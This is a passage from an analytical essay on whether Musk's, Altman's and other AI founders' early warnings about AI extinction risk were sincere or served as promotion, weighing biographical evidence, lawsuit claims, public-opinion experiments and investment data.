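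Private statements are better evidence than public ones of whether the fear was sincere, because someone pretending to be afraid has little reason to keep pretending without an audience to win over. According to Isaacson, Musk argued with Page about AI years before he had a laboratory to promote. OpenAI's founders expressed similar fears in their emails, but these are weaker evidence because Musk, who was funding OpenAI, read many of them.

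Musk's donation is also some evidence that his warnings were sincere. Some sceptics have said that he warned about AI to win the race to build it or to increase sales. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) replies that he gave $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before the first of these accusations. The date of the accusation proves nothing, because a donor can want good publicity at any time. The size of the gift is better evidence, as is the fact that Musk had no AI laboratory of his own when he made it.

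Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares have also replied to the charge, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, they argue that executives' motives are not evidence of how a superintelligent machine would behave. A danger may be real even if talking about it is profitable. They are right, but their reply doesn't answer Merchant's question, which is about companies.

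On the same page, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they spoke to Altman and Musk before OpenAI was founded and told them that the idea seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. If so, Altman and Musk's reason for starting a laboratory was not that they had mistaken the warnings for advice to build AI first, since one of the best-known writers giving those warnings had told them not to. They may have trusted themselves more than Google, or they may have wanted a laboratory for other reasons and ignored him.

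Yudkowsky and Soares do not date the conversations or quote from them. They also have a reason to stress their opposition, because Altman has publicly said that Yudkowsky played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

### Whether Altman echoed Musk

The most specific allegation of insincerity concerns only Altman. Musk alleged in his lawsuit that Altman had echoed Musk's concerns about AI to win his support.

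The two men described the risk in similar words. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) quotes Musk's guess in October 2014 that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat". Four months later, Altman wrote in a post that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". According to Merchant, they had begun emailing each other about AI in 2014, so Altman could easily have learned what worried Musk. Three months after his post, Altman asked Musk about starting a laboratory.

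A year before the post, Altman had written about AI without mentioning extinction. The change could be due to Musk, but Altman had also read Bostrom's book in the meantime. Musk had been recommending the same book, so the two may sound alike because they shared a source.

Altman also disagreed with Musk about timing, since he thought the danger was probably much further off. He could easily have agreed, which suggests he wasn't only trying to please Musk.

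Altman's later behaviour gives the allegation some support. Yudkowsky and Soares note that when he addressed Congress in 2023, he listed privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic effects as concerns, but not extinction. He may choose his warnings to suit his listeners. But the omission also weakens the claim that talk of extinction is good advertising, because he left it out when he had a national audience.

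At the trial, Altman said the founders wanted to keep AGI out of any one person's hands, and the verdict did not settle whose account was true. Altman did not need to convince Musk that AI was dangerous, because by early 2015 Musk had been saying so for months. At most, Altman's words could have persuaded Musk that Altman was a like-minded partner.

### What the founders gained

There is much better evidence that the founders benefited from their concern, whether or not it was sincere. Sutskever valued openness partly for recruiting, and Brockman saw the non-profit mission as an advantage over competitors. A laboratory that wanted to hire researchers away from Google needed to offer something besides money, and the chance to protect humanity was attractive.

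*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) lists many other benefits that critics have attributed to talk of existential risk. They say it makes a company's technology sound sophisticated, gives its executives influence over regulation, draws attention away from legal problems such as copyright, and encourages investment. They add that it sells newspapers, and that academics who join in may promote corporate interests without meaning to.

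The list describes the period after ChatGPT better than it describes 2014–2016, when OpenAI had no product to make sound impressive and no government was preparing rules that it could shape. Most of Merchant's evidence also comes from later years. He shows that OpenAI tended to use the term "AGI" at important moments in its fundraising, but he dates this from its 2018 charter. He is also careless about OpenAI's origins. His main text says Musk's famous argument was with Sergey Brin, Google's other founder, while his timeline correctly gives Page as the person Musk fell out with.

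Page, Zuckerberg and Li did not spread fear of AI, although their companies had the most AI to sell. One would expect them to have done so if fear sold AI. Zuckerberg thought that doomsday talk threatened the technology's benefits, and some people who gave warnings in 2015 shared this worry. That summer, thousands of researchers signed an open letter against autonomous weapons, an effort that Merchant says Musk led. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* notes that one of the letter's stated reasons was to avoid a major public backlash against AI. The signatories apparently expected frightening uses of AI to harm their field.

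Merchant plausibly answers that the fear helped newcomers. In 2015 Google was far ahead, so a warning about who might control AI hurt Google and made its new rival look necessary. This would explain why Musk and Altman warned about AI while Google and Facebook stayed calm. But Page and Zuckerberg may simply have thought the danger was exaggerated, as they told Musk.

Gates does not fit the pattern at all. He had no new laboratory to promote, and he never gave money to OpenAI.

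### Whether warnings make AI look more valuable

A warning could make AI look more valuable to an investor even if the person who gave it was sincere and gained nothing. Suppose an investor thinks a start-up has a 2% chance of building AGI and has never considered that AGI might cause human extinction. She reads a book like Bostrom's and decides that the start-up's chance is 4%, but that AGI would have a 30% chance of killing everyone. Her chance of living to collect the profits has risen from 2% to 2.8%. The book would make the investment less attractive to her only if it convinced her that AGI was more likely than not to kill everyone.

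The critics' claim therefore depends on whether a warning does more to convince people that AI will be powerful or that it will be dangerous. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), a theoretical paper on share prices, argues that investors buy AI shares partly as insurance, since the shares should rise if AI makes other sources of income less valuable. This demand raises the price, but in the paper's model the risk of extinction lowers it, because AI is most likely to kill everyone in the same futures where it would otherwise have made its owners rich. An investor who already believed that AI would be powerful would thus pay less for the shares after hearing that AI might end the world.

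The best experiments on the public come from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes.

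Reading a few headlines about extinction made people think AI was slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the increase was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. When the question used a ten-point scale, the increase was 0.31, but this was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

This result supports only the first step of the critics' argument, because a machine that could destroy the world would not necessarily be able to earn a profit. Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes across the three experiments, and none was willingness to invest. One was the "perceived power of AI", which would be a closer test, but they do not report the result in the main text of their article. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of related research, says that their experiments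 leave the effects on funding an open question.

People who know AI well seem harder to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts became slightly more concerned after reading short pieces on AI safety, but the change was too small to show that the reading caused it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk that March. The questions covered the size of the risk, people's confidence in their answers and the priority the problem deserved, so the answers do not show whether the audience came to see AI as a better investment.

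Warnings of extinction also seem to be a poor way to get the general public to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last.

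Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know what would make people sign a petition or contact a politician, which is very different from what would make them buy shares. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to mobilise the public on AI. Their method also only ranks messages against one another, so the lowest-ranked message could still have some effect. They add that Google searches for "AI extinction" remained very low even after hundreds of experts and executives signed a statement about it in 2023, so if the warnings were meant to attract public attention, they attracted little.

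*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) sorts 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles on AI risks from 2016 to 2025 by topic and tests whether a company's exposure to each topic is related to its share returns. Only misinformation had consistent results. The study starts too late to capture the reaction to Bostrom's book, and it covers listed companies, whereas DeepMind and OpenAI were both private when they first raised money.

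None of these studies measures whether a warning leads anyone to invest. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) looked into the claim, which a 2023 *Nature* editorial had made, and found "no evidence" for it. They thought ChatGPT had both prompted the warnings and attracted the investors, whose investment in generative AI had grown almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which has spread such warnings since 2014 and so has an interest in showing that they don't help AI companies. Still, the explanation also fits the earlier period, when the success of deep learning was both exciting investors and worrying Bostrom's readers.

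The investment figures in Merchant's report don't show whether the warnings were promotion. One set shows annual investment in AI growing from $45 million in 2010 to $310 million in 2015, and another shows it growing from $31 billion in 2015 to $98 billion in 2023. The two totals for 2015 differ by a factor of a hundred, so they must count very different things. Merchant also explains that low interest rates had made investors willing to back companies such as Uber and WeWork for years without a profit, and those companies raised billions of dollars without warning that their products might destroy humanity.

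Individual decisions are more informative than any of these totals, but they support different conclusions. Microsoft invested in OpenAI because of Google's progress, not Musk's fears. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI is the clearest case of a warning bringing money to a laboratory building AI, but Open Philanthropy was trying to make AI safer and did not expect a profit.
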